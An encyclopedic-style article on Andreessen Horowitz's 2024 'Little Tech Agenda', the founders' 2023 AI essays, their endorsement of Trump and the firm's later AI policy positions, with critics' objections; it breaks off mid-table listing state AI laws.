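# Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech Agenda" and AI policy

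## What Andreessen and his firm argued about AI in 2023

The Little Tech Agenda is a short political platform that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in July 2024. It argues that US government policy protects large companies and harms startups, especially in artificial intelligence (AI) and crypto (digital currencies and the software built around them). "Little Tech" is their term for technology startups, as opposed to Big Tech. The platform became a reference text for the tech right, a label for the Silicon Valley investors and founders who moved to the political right around 2024, partly over AI and crypto rules. Andreessen and Horowitz had already made most of its case about AI in 2023, in an essay in June, a manifesto in October and a post about political donations in December.

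The firm usually goes by a16z, for the sixteen letters between the first and last letters of its name. Karpf (2023), in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, counts it among the most influential venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. A venture capital firm pools outside investors' money into funds and buys shares in young companies, called portfolio companies. It charges the investors a fee, but its large profits come from exits, when a portfolio company is sold or lists on the stock market and the firm keeps part of the gain. Most startups fail, so a fund depends on the few that grow very large. That gives a16z a direct interest in any rule that slows young companies down or favours large, established companies (incumbents). The firm had a good deal at stake in AI. TIME, using figures from the news site The Information, reported that it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at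 least 10 more in 2023.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared on the firm's website on 6 June and runs to nearly 7,000 words. ChatGPT was six months old, and the heads of AI companies had begun to ask Congress for regulation. Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023) that Andreessen wrote the essay to answer a "hysterical freakout" over AI that he said had reached Washington.

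Andreessen begins with the value of intelligence. Smarter people, he writes, do better in almost everything that social scientists measure, from health to job performance, and human intelligence has raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He predicts that AI will add to that intelligence, giving every child an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist a tireless collaborator, and every military commander an adviser who helps avoid needless bloodshed. He also expects faster growth and higher wages, and concludes that developing AI is a moral obligation. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published an annotated copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen lists the successes of intelligence but leaves out the weapons. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, by an investor at the venture firm Point Nine, agrees with all of the promised benefits and disputes only the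 later part of the essay.

Andreessen then reviews five fears about AI and rejects four of them. He argues that AI will not cause mass unemployment, because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Machines lower prices, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. He also argues that AI will not concentrate wealth, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. Others fear that AI will damage society through hateful or false output, but he thinks restricting that output would do more harm. Having watched the disputes over moderation on social media, he expects any system of restrictions on AI output to grow without limit.

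Andreessen calls the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the prediction of extinction unscientific because those who make it name no observation that would refute it. He spends longer attacking their motives. He writes that some engineers confess guilt to advertise the importance of their work, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement has the marks of an apocalypse cult.

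Jacobs does not believe AI will cause extinction either, which gives his criticism more weight. He wrote that Andreessen promised to take the arguments on their merits but then resorted to name-calling. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when it teaches children, but as a mere program when someone asks whether it is dangerous. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster works only if AI remains a passive tool, yet he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". AI could also cause harm without wanting to, just as a chess program beats its opponent without having desires and a reactor can melt down without malice. Andreessen's category-error argument answers the fear, familiar from films, that machines will acquire an animal's malice, but it does not rule out people building something powerful and failing to control it. Andreessen's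 demand for a testable hypothesis is stronger, though it applies equally to the forecast that AI will be safe.

### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen's more durable idea is that a regulation can have both sincere supporters and people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, and Andreessen illustrates it with the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, grew rich once the ban removed their legal competitors.

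Andreessen applies this to AI. In his account, a new technology sets off a moral panic. Sincere reformers, the Baptists of the story, demand laws to prevent a disaster, and their good reputation lends the cause credibility. Company heads who would profit from such laws join in. Because the executives are cynical and the reformers naive, the executives get the rules they want. The result, which bewilders the reformers, is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In AI this would mean a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from startups and from open source AI (models that anyone may download, run and alter).

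He described the mechanism more concretely on one of the firm's podcasts that July. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.*, reported him as saying that big companies want a barrier that would require anyone in the AI business to have "fleets of lawyers" and work through long compliance checklists. The argument is economically sound, because a legal department costs nearly the same for a small company as for a large one. An incumbent can easily absorb that cost, while a startup with ten employees may not survive it. It is less clear which big companies he meant, because a spokesperson for a16z declined to give examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among the executives who had testified in Congress in May, many of whom went on to call for regulation. Andreessen himself sat on the board of Meta, which is also an incumbent.

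His only evidence that the Bootleggers win is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He correctly notes that its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger. But their size now does not show who shaped the law, and several of them had already grown by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before it existed.

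The theory also has a gap, since a danger can be real even if someone profits from the rule against it. Smoke alarm makers profit from fire codes, for example, but house fires remain dangerous. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that Bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. The theory therefore supports advice on how to draft a law. If startups cannot bear a law's fixed costs, legislators can exempt them, and a rule that binds only the largest developers does not protect those developers from small rivals.

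The same suspicion applies to a16z, which invests in AI startups and can profit from the absence of a rule just as other companies can profit from its presence. Jacobs complained that Andreessen inquires into everyone's motives but his own. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who generally shares Andreessen's view of AI, raised the matter more gently in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He said he seldom interviews venture capitalists because they find it hard not to talk their book, that is, to promote what they own. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests of course never did so. The reply is fair, but it weakens his own charge as much as the one against him, because if everyone in the debate has an interest, pointing that out doesn't settle the debate.

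### Misuse, China and the closing plan

Andreessen shares only the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but he wants no new restrictions on the technology to meet it. Hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, he argues, so governments should enforce existing law and ban any new harmful uses that turn up. They should also use AI to defend against computer attacks, disease and terrorism. Suppressing AI itself would, in his view, take a world government that watched every computer. The firm's later programme for AI law grew from this distinction between rules on what people do with AI and rules on how companies build it. The distinction is persuasive for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and order compensation, but punishment comes too late for an engineered epidemic, where the outcome depends on whether defences have kept pace.

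Andreessen ends with what he calls the single greatest risk, that China will achieve global dominance in AI and the United States and its allies will not. The Chinese Communist Party, he writes, sees AI as a tool for controlling a population and intends to spread it abroad through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He answers with Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and concludes that America should drive AI into its economy as fast as it can. Treating speed as having no downside depends on the essay's earlier dismissal of the problem of controlling AI, because if powerful AI is hard to control, the winner of the race meets that problem first.

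The plan with which he closes has five parts:

- Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but should not obtain a cartel under government protection.
- Startups should do the same, and should face no rivals whom the government protects and receive no government aid.
- Open source AI should spread freely, with no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
- Governments and companies should together use AI for defence, and also against problems such as disease and malnutrition.
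- The private sector, scientists and governments should combine to secure Western dominance over China.

In the podcast *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado, a partner at the firm, discussed the plan's underlying principle, that the free market should decide the future of AI (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). The plan departs from that principle in its last part, which calls for the full power of government. The third part is also hard to reconcile with the fifth, since Chinese laboratories could download any model that is open to everyone. Andreessen did not yet treat large companies as the opponent. He calls them "jewels of modern capitalism" and values startups partly because they push large companies to do better.

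### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, widened the case from AI to technology as a whole. Andreessen writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, technology is the only lasting source of growth, and free markets are the best way to produce technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society.

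Andreessen makes a moral claim about AI that goes beyond the June essay. He argues that AI could remove many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI will cause avoidable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Delay can cause deaths. If a useful drug arrives a year late, the patients it would have saved in that year die. But delay also prevents the deaths that a faulty product would have caused. Governments require drug trials for this reason, and few people consider the trials murder. Whether slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevents depends on the size and likelihood of both the benefits and the harms, and Andreessen does not estimate either.

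Andreessen then lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He writes that society has suffered a "demoralization campaign" for six decades, under names that include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. He adds socialism, bureaucracy, the experts of the "ivory tower" and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. The list also includes regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels, which he had criticized in June. He treats concern about AI as a symptom rather than a position, because he believes that people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and need help to find their way out.

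Andreessen describes all this as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with adherents on the left and the right. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and he is plainly right about the politics at least. Andreessen takes a political side when he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals", and when he lists Friedrich Hayek, Milton Friedman and Ayn Rand's fictional hero John Galt among his patron saints.

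Political scientist Henry Farrell made the objection most relevant to the later agenda. In a passage that appears in Jabberwocking's blog post *Progress is good*, he calls the manifesto a credo for a religion of progress, one that teaches investors and founders that "profits and progress point in exactly the same direction". Andreessen's best answer is the Nordhaus figure. If inventors keep a fiftieth of the value they create, their profits indicate far larger gains for everyone else. But an average over past inventions cannot identify which new one will be an exception, and the estimate covers only who receives a technology's value and leaves out who bears the damage.

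Karpf, who had joined in the widespread ridicule of the manifesto, thought it hardly needed to persuade anyone, because Andreessen's circle was rich enough to do without good arguments. He thought the text served as a shibboleth, a way for members of Silicon Valley to recognize one another. The firm has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued the founders' podcast about it (Horowitz and Andreessen 2023). Andreessen has grown more cautious about timing, though. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), a podcast posted in April, he argued that AI utopians and doomers both expect change to come too quickly, given how messy a world of eight billion people is.

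### Horowitz's announcement of December 2023

Two months after the manifesto, on 14 December, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would support political candidates for the first time. His reason was a stronger version of the Bootlegger theory, which now treated the large companies described as jewels in June as an opposing interest. He wrote that Big Tech already had ample representation in Washington and cared more about regulatory capture and preserving its monopolies than about a good technological future, so startups needed a voice of their own.

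Horowitz supported some regulation. He praised the internet rules of the 1990s and asked for clear regulation of crypto to drive out bad actors, but he blamed misguided rules for killing nuclear power. On AI, he wanted the law to govern how systems behave, without "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations engineers count to measure the computing that goes into a model. Six weeks before Horowitz made this argument, President Biden had ordered developers to report to the government on models whose training used more than a set number of FLOPs.

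He called the firm "non-partisan, one issue voters". It would back any candidate who supported an optimistic future built on technology, oppose any who wanted to choke off important technologies, and donate only for that purpose. A donor with this policy stays non-partisan only while both parties have candidates on each side of the issue. a16z would also judge for itself whether a rule choked off a technology or just regulated it, even though it owned shares in the companies those rules would bind.

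## The July 2024 document, its argument and its first critics

Almost seven months after Horowitz's announcement, the firm turned its single issue into a platform with *The Little Tech Agenda*, posted on 5 July (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). It calls bad government policy the greatest threat to Little Tech. Whatever politicians' party or views on other issues, the firm promises to back those who support Little Tech, oppose those who don't, and work in good faith with those in the middle who would like to help but have concerns.

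"The Little Tech Agenda" is less than a third as long as Andreessen's June 2023 essay. The founders give no figures for the harm they describe and name no agency or official as responsible for it, so readers have to know the disputes of mid-2024 to follow their complaints.

### The case for startups

Andreessen and Horowitz write that America led the twentieth century in technology, in its economy and in military strength. They argue that technology strengthens the economy and the armed forces, growth pays for research and weapons, and military dominance keeps foreign enemies from crushing the other two. They place startups at the front of American technology, "From Edison and Ford to Hughes and Lockheed to SpaceX and Tesla". By this reasoning, a policy that harms startups weakens the whole country.

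The technology blog Disconnect objected that many of these companies relied heavily on government support and contracts. Andreessen and Horowitz partly acknowledge this by crediting university, government and corporate laboratories and long-term public spending on research. New companies may still matter as much as the two men believe, but public money helped these companies succeed.

The founders then argue that once a successful startup dominates its market, its managers "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot satisfy, and the government ends up enforcing a monopoly or a cartel. Without competition, they say, productivity growth slows, living standards stagnate, and politics becomes a fight over who takes what from whom. As evidence, they point out that productivity grows more slowly now than it did before the 1970s, despite the computer and the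 internet, and that prices in health care, education and housing have soared.

Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, but venture capital grew enormously in the decades that followed. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, asked why decades of weak growth became a problem only once investors began to worry about their portfolios. If thousands of new technology companies did not restore fast growth, a shortage of startups is unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown. The three expensive sectors are also weak evidence against Big Tech, which dominates none of them. Rules in those sectors protect insiders, but in housing the insiders are often homeowners, and Disconnect recalled that Andreessen himself had opposed new housing in Atherton, California.

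### Six complaints and two claims

The founders first blame incumbents, then claim that the American government has become far more hostile to startups. Both claims can be true, but different facts support them. A captured agency does what large companies want, whereas a hostile agency restrains a new industry for its own reasons and may also restrain large companies. Only one of the six complaints directly supports the claim about capture.

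| Complaint | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Agencies use investigations, prosecutions and threats against blockchain (crypto) companies | Hostility |
| Agencies are starting to treat AI the same way | Hostility |
| Agencies press banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike | Hostility |
| Agencies stop large companies from buying startups | Hostility, and it counts against capture |
| Federal buyers, above all in defence and intelligence, favour incumbents | Capture |
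| The government proposes a tax on unrealized capital gains | Hostility, though towards large fortunes in general |

The crypto complaint was about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the markets for shares and other investments, and its chairman, Gary Gensler. Gensler held that most crypto tokens are investments under existing law, so the companies that sell them must register and disclose what they are selling. According to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024), the founders replied that the SEC was punishing companies case by case and "going outside the law", but left out that regulators had grown stricter after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder's fraud came to light. Lopatto, in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, pointed out that Congress had passed no crypto law, and that the SEC's case against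 the crypto company Ripple dated from Trump's first term.

The founders have a fair point that an honest startup cannot easily comply with rules it learns from lawsuits against other companies. But the episode does not look like regulatory capture. Biden vetoed a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold their customers' crypto, and the veto kept new business from the largest incumbents in finance.

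The complaint about banks has a similar background. Crypto founders said that banks were closing their accounts without giving a reason. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen alleged in November 2024 that the federal government had pressed banks to cut off his business partners and Horowitz's father, the writer David Horowitz. The three main federal bank regulators had said in January 2023 that they neither prohibited nor discouraged service to any class of customer, but in the same statement they warned banks about fraud and sudden withdrawals in crypto. One of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also asked a number of banks in letters to pause their crypto activities. The letters make the charge of pressure credible, but they concerned the banks' own crypto products and do not show that an official ordered any founder's account closed.

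The agencies had so far done little that was new on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, had warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they must give a proper reason for refusing credit even when they use an AI model. Lopatto thought these rules had more to do with "old-fashioned lying" than with technology. They also match Andreessen's own advice, from June 2023, to use existing law against misuse of AI.

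Biden's order of October 2023 went further. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to disclose their plans for the model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Horowitz said such a rule would snuff out Little Tech. But Biden's chief technology adviser, Arati Prabhakar, said no existing model exceeded the general limit, so the rule could hurt startups only later, if their own models exceeded it.

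The complaint about acquisitions fits the theory of regulatory capture worst. Under its chair Lina Khan, the FTC was scrutinizing deals between large technology companies and startups more closely. Companies that had captured the agency would hardly have let it obstruct their own purchases. The founders try to use this to support their case by writing that the government blocks sales to "the same big companies" that it favours in other ways. But they are still asking, on behalf of startups that compete with Big Tech, that Big Tech be free to buy those startups.

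In military purchasing, long contracts and complicated procedures do favour companies that already know them. Disconnect replied that the Pentagon was already changing how it buys, and that SpaceX was not an incumbent when it won its first major contracts. The SpaceX example can support either side, since the company had to sue the Air Force in 2014 to compete for some launches.

### The proposals, and what the founders left out

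Deregulation is only part of what the founders want in place of these policies. Their six proposals are:

- reform of health care, education and housing to end regulatory capture there
- a manufacturing sector that the country rebuilds around automation and AI
- new defence companies that build autonomous and AI-based weapons
- environmental reform to encourage nuclear power
- more high-skilled immigration, including for foreign graduates of American universities
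- a programme across the whole government to help American technology companies abroad, against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU"

Several of these proposals need an active state with money to spend, which is why Karpf denied that the founders were real libertarians. The last proposal also blurs the line between Big Tech and Little Tech. The Digital Markets Act, one of the main European laws on technology companies, binds only a handful of very large platforms and makes them open up to smaller rivals. A government that fought it would help Google and Apple, sometimes at the expense of startups.

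"The Little Tech Agenda" retains two ideas from the 2023 essays, regulatory capture and the contest with China. Andreessen had learned how useful it was to bring up China in Washington. In July 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials who disliked technology companies talked quite differently about AI once China came up. The agenda's opposition to Big Tech came from Horowitz's December 2023 announcement, and Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had returned to it in an April podcast, *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

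"The Little Tech Agenda" omits the risks of AI, the main subject of Andreessen's June 2023 essay. It mentions AI three times, as a target of regulators, a tool for factories and a basis for weapons. It also leaves out the sincere reformers of his Baptists and Bootleggers story, so no one in it supports a rule because of a real danger. This makes the platform easier to agree with, because a reader who worries about AI finds nothing in it to dispute, but it also leaves Andreessen and Horowitz with no way to tell which rules are worth their cost to startups.

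### The endorsement of Trump

Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode about the platform, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) announced that they would support Donald Trump. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. According to the topic list published with the episode (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024), about 20 of the 90 minutes were on AI, 15 on crypto and 13 on tax.

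The founders returned to capture when they discussed AI. Andreessen said that Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and that the administration believed only two or three companies mattered. He also described a White House meeting where the founders objected that regulating AI models meant regulating mathematics. He said an official answered that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and would do the same to any area of mathematics that led in a bad direction. Horowitz gave a milder version to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, in which the official said the government had the power to do this but did not announce a plan to use it. Horowitz said he suggested that restricting models would amount to outlawing some mathematics, and the official replied, "Yes, we can do that."

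After the election, Andreessen added that officials had told the founders that spring not to bother with AI startups, because the government would not let them succeed. Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed this. According to TechCrunch, he said he had sat in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI. Altman could speak only for the meetings he attended, and OpenAI would have been one of those few companies. When an interviewer raised the charge that large AI companies want rules that keep out small rivals, Altman said he wanted regulation only for new and untested work at the frontier, Fox Business reported in *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Neither side has produced a record of the meetings, but the policy Biden signed was a reporting requirement.

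Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) described crypto as the grievance that the firm's founders seemed to take most personally. But Andreessen said the final straw was a proposed tax on unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. Biden's Treasury had proposed a rate of 25 per cent for people worth more than $100 million. A founder who owns half of a company that investors value at $400 million has gained about $200 million on paper and would owe up to $50 million, but she may have little cash, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Andreessen predicted that startup founders would have to give up more and more of their companies, that talented people would go to work for Google instead, and that venture capital would end.

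Any tax of this kind has to deal with that problem, and the Treasury's proposal tried to. People with less than a fifth of their wealth in easily tradable assets could defer the tax on their other assets until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. This would have covered the founder in the example, though perhaps not an investor who also held a fortune in listed shares. Horowitz conceded in the episode that the proposal would probably not pass.

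Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks the real reason a16z's founders backed Trump was access. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, from June 2026, he quotes their complaints that Biden would not see them and that Gensler had ignored at least six requests for a meeting, and sets these beside their pleasure at a three-hour dinner with Trump. The same passages show that they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that startups suffer because they do not show up in Washington, at least for startups backed by a16z. Masnick cannot prove a motive from this, since anyone who wants a policy changed will prefer the candidate who listens.

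His other point is harder to answer, because the founders had feared a government that decided who could use the most powerful models, and the candidate they chose to prevent this ended up doing it. Trump did revoke Biden's order. But Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that in June 2026 his administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Under Biden, the government had tested models by voluntary agreement with their developers, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). The founders could not have known this would happen when they made their choice in 2024, but two years later Masnick found no public sign that they regretted it.

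### Does "tech right" fit?

The label fits the endorsement better than it fits the platform. All six complaints concern policies of a Democratic administration, and Disconnect called the claim to ignore party a pretence, arguing that the founders knew which party would be more open to their demands. Karpf attributed the wider shift in Silicon Valley to Khan's three-plus years at the FTC. But whichever party is in power will attract most complaints about government, and Andreessen and Horowitz said they had voted for Democrats until then.

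In October, Horowitz and his wife planned a "significant" donation to Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, whom they had known for years (Carson and McBride, 2024, *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support*). He told his staff that the gift was personal and that the firm would not change its position, because Harris had not yet said what her technology policy would be. Although few single-issue voters give money to both sides, this was consistent with the platform's rule.

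Immigration is a better test, because it is one of the founders' six proposals and Trump disagreed with them on it. Lopatto noted that in the 2018 fiscal year, under Trump, the government refused almost a quarter of applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use, up from about 13 per cent the year before. By 2022 the rate was 2 per cent. In the episode the founders mentioned immigration only to explain which chart Trump had turned to look at when a gunman shot at him. So they did choose on the basis of the platform, but they gave far more weight to tax, crypto and AI than to immigration.

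### The investors' wish list

Karpf had offered an explanation for that ranking on 11 July, before the endorsement. He called the platform "a VC wish list" and described a16z as an investment portfolio whose partners are financial managers who spend money on politics to protect it. In his account, they want light rules for crypto and AI because they hold companies in both, and they want the government as a customer for their companies. They object to Big Tech when it competes with those companies but welcome it when it buys them, because a sale lets investors cash out. They oppose a tax on unrealized gains because they hold large gains that it would cover.

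This explains the list better than the founders' own theory does. Neither capture nor hostility to new industries explains why a defence of small companies should cover both the freedom to sell them to Google and a tax that starts at $100 million, but an investor's interest explains both. That interest does not make the demands wrong. More visas for engineers, for example, would help a16z but also many people with no connection to it. Karpf also goes too far when he concludes that the platform has nothing to do with innovation, and he wrongly expected the firm to drop the phrase "Little Tech" before 2026.

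Lopatto put the objection about acquisitions as a dilemma. Either Andreessen and Horowitz do not mind Big Tech growing, and it may buy what it likes, or they want startups to compete with it, and regulators should block such deals. They have a good answer. Few startups reach the stock market, so most exits are sales, and many of the founders, early employees and investors who make money from a sale invest it in new startups. If regulators block sales, investors expect lower returns from every new company and fund fewer of them, including fewer that might one day challenge Google. A startup that fails as an independent business may also have a product or team that a large company would use well.

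The reply has limits, because the FTC was not trying to stop all sales. A startup that could not sell to one of the largest companies could still look for a smaller buyer, probably at a lower price. The dispute therefore depends on how much investment relies on the highest bidders, and how many future competitors disappear when those bidders buy them. The founders offer no evidence on either. In Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, from April 2025, Charles Hudson, who runs the early-stage venture firm Precursor Ventures, suggested that buyers are also scarce because Big Tech companies have grown so large, and employ so many developers, that buying startups appeals to them less. If he is right, a friendlier FTC would bring back only some of the lost sales.

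Hudson gives the founders more support on lobbying. He thinks that companies such as Google have grown too big to care about the problems of small ones, and that small startups lack the resources to take part in politics. A company with ten employees and a year's cash cannot keep an office in Washington, so if anyone argues its case there, it will probably be an investor with stakes in hundreds of such companies. Gary Shapiro, who heads the Consumer Technology Association, denied that startups needed separate lobbying, saying that Big Tech and Little Tech "agree on everything" outside a few narrow areas. But his association represents the whole industry, which gives it reason to play down a split. On mergers, some startups have reason to disagree with their own investors. Like a16z, a founder who hopes to sell to Google wants an FTC that allows such acquisitions, but one who hopes to compete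 with Google may be better off if the FTC stops it from buying her rivals.

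## From the document to a programme for AI law, 2024 to 2026

The only complaint about AI regulation in "The Little Tech Agenda" was that federal agencies were starting to treat AI companies as they treated crypto companies. a16z spent the next two years working out which AI laws it would accept and which level of government should write them.

### SB 1047 and the statement with Microsoft

That summer, California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would also have had to hold back any model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of at least $500 million in damage.

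a16z campaigned against the bill, and its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the thresholds were arbitrary and would burden startups. If the founders' theory of regulatory capture were right, the largest developers should have welcomed a law that only they could afford to obey. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, and Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

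Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how they were used, which was close to a16z's view. But he also warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law.

A month later Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the chief executive and the president of Microsoft. The four asked governments to concentrate on people who misuse AI, to enforce existing law, and to add new rules only where the benefits exceed the costs. Microsoft was an odd partner for a campaign against Big Tech. It was OpenAI's largest backer, and in 2023 it had proposed that the government license the most capable models, the kind of scheme Andreessen had called a cartel. By late 2024, however, Microsoft wanted much the same AI law as Andreessen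 Horowitz.

### Use and development rules

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, turned this position into a slogan in January 2025 with *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He argues that American law has nearly always regulated how people use a technology rather than how companies build it. Congress never regulated the protocols that carry web pages and email, and courts punish hammer attacks but don't tell anyone how to make hammers. Like Andreessen in 2023, Perault wants governments to enforce existing law, and he adds that prosecutors may need training to bring cases involving AI.

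His history is selective. Governments do regulate how companies design cars, aircraft and medicines, because one defect can hurt thousands of people before any court hears a case. The analogy assumes that a powerful AI model is more like a hammer than an aircraft, which is the point in dispute.

Perault also argues that development rules do not protect anyone directly. In a16z's spring 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, for example, he doubted that making a company write an impact assessment would prevent much fraud. He is probably right about fraud. But SB 1047 and the laws that followed it were about catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and for those it matters whether a developer looked for the danger before releasing the model. Development rules can also create a record of what a developer knew, which prosecutors need to show that it was careless.

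### The federal roadmap

In March 2025 the firm sent the White House science office *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). At the end of that year, its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* set out for Congress what a federal law should contain. Four of the roadmap's nine parts concern public investment in workers, infrastructure and research, and the use of AI by government agencies. The others cover harmful uses, children, national security, transparency, and the division of powers between Congress and the states.

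On harmful uses, a16z wants Congress to confirm that criminal, civil rights, consumer and competition laws apply when someone uses AI, and to give agencies money and experts to enforce them. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. For older minors, companies would have to offer parental controls, state that the system is not a human or a licensed professional, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

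The transparency rule is much thinner. The developer of a base model, meaning a general model that others can adapt, would have to disclose:

- who built it
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

a16z compares this to a nutrition label. Most developers already publish these facts when they release a model, and none of them concerns safety. A developer would not have to report what its tests found, how it guards against theft of the model, or whether the model had been involved in an accident. The firm also wants to exempt "less powerful models" but gives no measure of power, although it rejects the usual one, the amount of computing that went into training.

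The national security section goes further than anything the founders had written before. It suggests that a federal office test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and for their ability to evade human control. In 2023, Andreessen had dismissed a danger closely related to the last of these. But a16z does not propose requiring developers to submit their models or act on the results. The firm also changed its position on subsidies. In his 2023 plan, Andreessen said startups should get no government aid, whereas the roadmap proposes a national institute that would give them computing power and data.

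Congress would take charge of rules on model development. States would keep their power to regulate harmful uses, including through laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and would keep the lead in fields such as insurance and education. A state could still punish a company whose hiring software discriminates, but it could no longer make a developer publish a safety plan or report a dangerous failure. The roadmap puts almost nothing in place of those duties, so its main effect on the largest developers would be to free them from state safety laws.

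### The cost of compliance

The firm's case against development rules rests mainly on the burden of compliance. Appenzeller, a partner who invests in AI startups, describes a typical one in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a podcast with Perault from autumn 2025. The startup has about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Writing an impact report, which Google could leave to its lawyers, would take these people away from their product.

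In an example with invented figures, one version of a law costs every company it covers $1 million a year, regardless of size, while a second version exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million (10 per cent of revenue) | Nothing |
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2 per cent) | $1 million (0.2 per cent) |
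| $100 billion | $1 million (0.001 per cent) | $1 million (0.001 per cent) |

Without an exemption, the small company pays a tenth of its revenue, which is 10,000 times the giant's share and could easily decide whether it survives. With the exemption, it pays nothing. The company at the threshold still pays a larger share than the giant, but the law would have to cost it $50 million to take a tenth of its revenue. In practice the gap is a little narrower, because costs are not completely fixed and a company with more models has more to report.

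The actual laws all have thresholds of some kind.

| Law | Developers it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, or who spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
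| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Those who had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | Replaced before it took effect |
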